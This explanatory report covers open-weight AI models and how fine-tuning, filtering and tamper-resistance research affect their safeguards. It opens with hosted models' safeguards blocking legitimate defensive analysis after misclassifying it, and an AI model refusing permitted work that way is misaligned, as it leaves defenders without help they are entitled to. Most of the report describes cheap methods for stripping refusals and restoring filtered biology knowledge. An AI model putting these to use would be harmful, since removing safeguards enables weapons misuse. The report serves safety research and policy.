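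Defenders also need substitute models. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked some of its analysis because they misclassified the work as an attack. Its staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Open-weight models came much closer to the best hosted ones during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than a year. Raschka estimated that by early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in general ability. Moonshot had reported that the earlier Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, though it trailed the best hosted models overall.

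In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. They accepted that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need tools comparable to those attackers have. A ban in one country would have limited reach. The United States could order American hosts to remove a Chinese model, but the developer could still publish it in China.

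## What fine-tuning does to built-in limits

An exact copy of a model's weights keeps the limits the developer trained into it, but fine-tuning can remove them, sometimes for less than $100. How well a limit holds depends on whether the developer put it in the model's behaviour, in its knowledge or on a server the user can't reach.

### Refusing and not knowing

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then trains it to behave in certain ways, such as refusing to help build a weapon. This fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities a model already has. A little more training can therefore bring back abilities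 that the developer's fine-tuning suppressed.

A model's refusals aren't permanent, because further training adjusts the weights towards whatever the examples reward, no matter who chose them. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), models can lose their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless material. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may therefore end up with one that refuses less.

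Fine-tuning a model to help with a subject it never learned takes more work than fine-tuning a model to stop refusing, because there is no existing knowledge to recover. Someone has to find reliable material on the subject and pay to train the model on it.

A user of a hosted model may get a request past a classifier on the server by rewording it, but can't retrain the classifier or switch it off.

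| Limit | Someone who has the weights | Someone with hosted access only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Can remove it cheaply | Can retrain it away only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
| Missing knowledge | Can restore it with suitable material and more training | Can supply facts in a prompt, or fine-tune if the developer allows it |
| Classifier on the server | Can run the model without it | Can sometimes evade it but can't remove it |

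### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that determined attackers may retrain a model rather than use it as released. The team therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's delayed gpt-oss models, to be as dangerous as possible before OpenAI published it.

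OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI assumed that an attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

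The team easily removed the model's refusals. The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make it better at biology and hacking, and compared it with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. In biology, the team also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
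|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated attacks on networks | Both scored 0% without hints | No comparison |

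The retrained model beat the human experts' score on the long answers about biological threats, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. It still trailed experts at finding errors in protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

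Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one attacking a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

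OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed these tests and concluded that gpt-oss was below High. Another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and their results contributed to the decision to publish it.

### Reservations about the gpt-oss study

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but didn't share them. Outsiders could therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to High.

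The review was also narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The study left out attackers with more resources than the assumed attacker, as well as indirect routes to misuse, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for honest reasons and publishes a version that others misuse. METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve the published review, though METR said this did not change its conclusions.

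Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, because they had little specialised training material and used simple software tools. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher after similar training, and this makes their conclusion about marginal risk more convincing. But they warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could together still reach the High level.

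The result applies to a model from 2025 and can't be used to defend the stronger open-weight models that followed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats tests under malicious fine-tuning as necessary for judging the worst case, but few developers report them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model with published results from such tests done before release.

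### Deep Ignorance

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. The halving had no substantial effect. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered more aggressively. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the most strictly filtered model, software removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had caught. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

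The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on roughly 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, in the filtered models.

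Filtering did not stop models from answering questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the defences held when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied such a passage.

O'Brien and colleagues argued that giving a filtered model a search tool may add little danger, because a person who can find a dangerous passage can read it without the model. This is true of a simple fact, but a capable model could also explain and combine technical papers that a novice wouldn't understand. The filtered model's ability to use information it retrieves could even be useful if the model is hosted, because the developer could let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge.

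Ten thousand steps of training cost little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing power if the attacker already had suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that more steps add little expense, but thought that finding good training data could be a serious obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the fairly harmless text that O'Brien and colleagues used as a substitute, along with its tests.

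The study's models were also much weaker than the best open ones, and the tests used multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, so the results don't show how the filter would affect a real attempt to make a weapon.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with virology but not to be insulting. Hacking may fall in between, because it overlaps with ordinary programming.

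### Tamper-resistant weights

A model is tamper-resistant if removing its safeguards takes considerable effort. Much of the research on tamper resistance focuses on making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. The best of these methods still withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to the Singapore Consensus. Tse and colleagues noted that some unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers had defeated leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

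Leaving material out of pretraining has worked better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. In models with up to 1.8 billion weights, this harmed useful abilities less for the same amount of removal, and it became more effective as the models grew. They still considered filtering imprecise because their classifier removed text related to a dangerous subject, not just text that taught a dangerous skill.

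Filtering also produces one fixed set of abilities, so a developer that wants a version with virology for vaccine researchers and one without it for everyone else has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM that needs only one training run. It adds a small group of weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The model's shared weights learn from ordinary text as usual, but they learn from virology text only some of the time, while the virology module always learns from it. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for the public and leave on for trusted users. With four subjects, switching modules on or off gives 2^4 = 16 possible versions of the model.

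Roland and colleagues measured how much of an ability was left with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same error ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 0.6 means the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as an ordinary model that has completed 60% of its training. In one experiment, the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for data filtering, which left the unlabelled material in the training data. Neither ratio is close to zero, partly because general language skills help a model predict text on any subject.

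When the researchers labelled all the data, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. It needed a fifth of the computing power that filtering did to produce five combinations. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering, but the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expected that an attacker with more data could partly restore the knowledge. The experiments therefore support GRAM more strongly as a way to create tiers than as a way to protect published weights from a determined attacker.

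Anthropic collaborated on the research but hasn't used GRAM in any production Claude model and isn't sure it will. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Ideally, a developer could guarantee how much training a safeguard can survive. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures this as the expected number of steps before the model's average error on the attacker's examples falls to a chosen level. The number depends on the examples and the training method, so a guarantee has to specify which attacks it covers. A capable model may quickly learn a subject even if its weights contain little information about it, so showing that they contain little isn't enough. According to the *International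 AI Safety Report 2026*, it is uncertain how well such safeguards would work against real attackers.

### Data exclusion in biological models

Some AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers often publish the weights of these models and rely mainly on leaving data on dangerous viruses out of the training data as a safeguard. For example, Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants.

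Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses excluded from its training data improved some of its dual-use abilities. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports another team's finding that harmful knowledge may persist inside the model even without those viruses in its training data. Black and colleagues had no otherwise identical Evo 2 trained on all the data for comparison, so it was unclear how much ability the exclusion had removed.

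Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral data. They then tested how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral data in training but by only 0.071 without it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Excluding viral data therefore reduced the intended ability specifically, and did so more in larger models. However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, so the average overstates the effect on several others.

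Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows how much computation it took to make the models predict viral sequences as well as an unfiltered model. An exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations, and the costs assume $4 per hour for a high-end processor.

| Model size (weights) | Computing power (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
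| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The largest model in the table is 20 times the size of the smallest and took 32 to 83 times as much computing power to restore. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times the size of the largest would cost roughly $10,000 to $70,000. This is a long extrapolation from three sizes, but even the higher figure is far below the budget OpenAI assumed for someone attacking gpt-oss.

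The costs leave out the work of finding suitable sequences. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so a shortage of data protects protein models much less than it might protect a model like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald and colleagues also measured skill at predicting viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They concluded that developers may need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Restricting the data could work because the models needed examples from a virus family to predict it well.

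GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that excluding data from training slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them. It also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models, so attackers' lack of technical skill may protect these models less than it used to.

### Hosted fine-tuning as a permission

A developer can let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that copy. The copy may still be less safe than the original. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which 10 examples were enough to make a model answer harmful questions. But the developer can refuse the fine-tuning job, test the copy or withdraw it.

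Training on harmless material can also weaken refusals, so checking the uploaded examples isn't enough. The same paper proposes an AI auditing agent that inspects the examples, questions the model before and after training, and then gives the fine-tuning job a risk level. A developer could use that rating to approve low-risk jobs automatically and send the others to a person. The developer could also set tiers, such as letting any customer change a model's writing style but allowing only verified laboratories to train it on virology.

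OpenAI is instead closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

| From | Who can start a new fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had already used the service |
| 2 July 2026 | Only those that had also used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody |

Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. OpenAI had already scheduled fine-tuned versions of several older models, including GPT-4, to shut down on 23 October 2026.

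OpenAI gave no reason for closing the service, so the closure shouldn't be counted as a safety measure. One customer guessed on the company's forum that the aim was to save money. The closure will remove one way of weakening the safeguards on OpenAI's hosted models. It will also push some honest customers towards open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without anyone checking the examples or the result. Keeping the service open to verified customers would prevent some of this shift, though OpenAI would have to pay for the checks.
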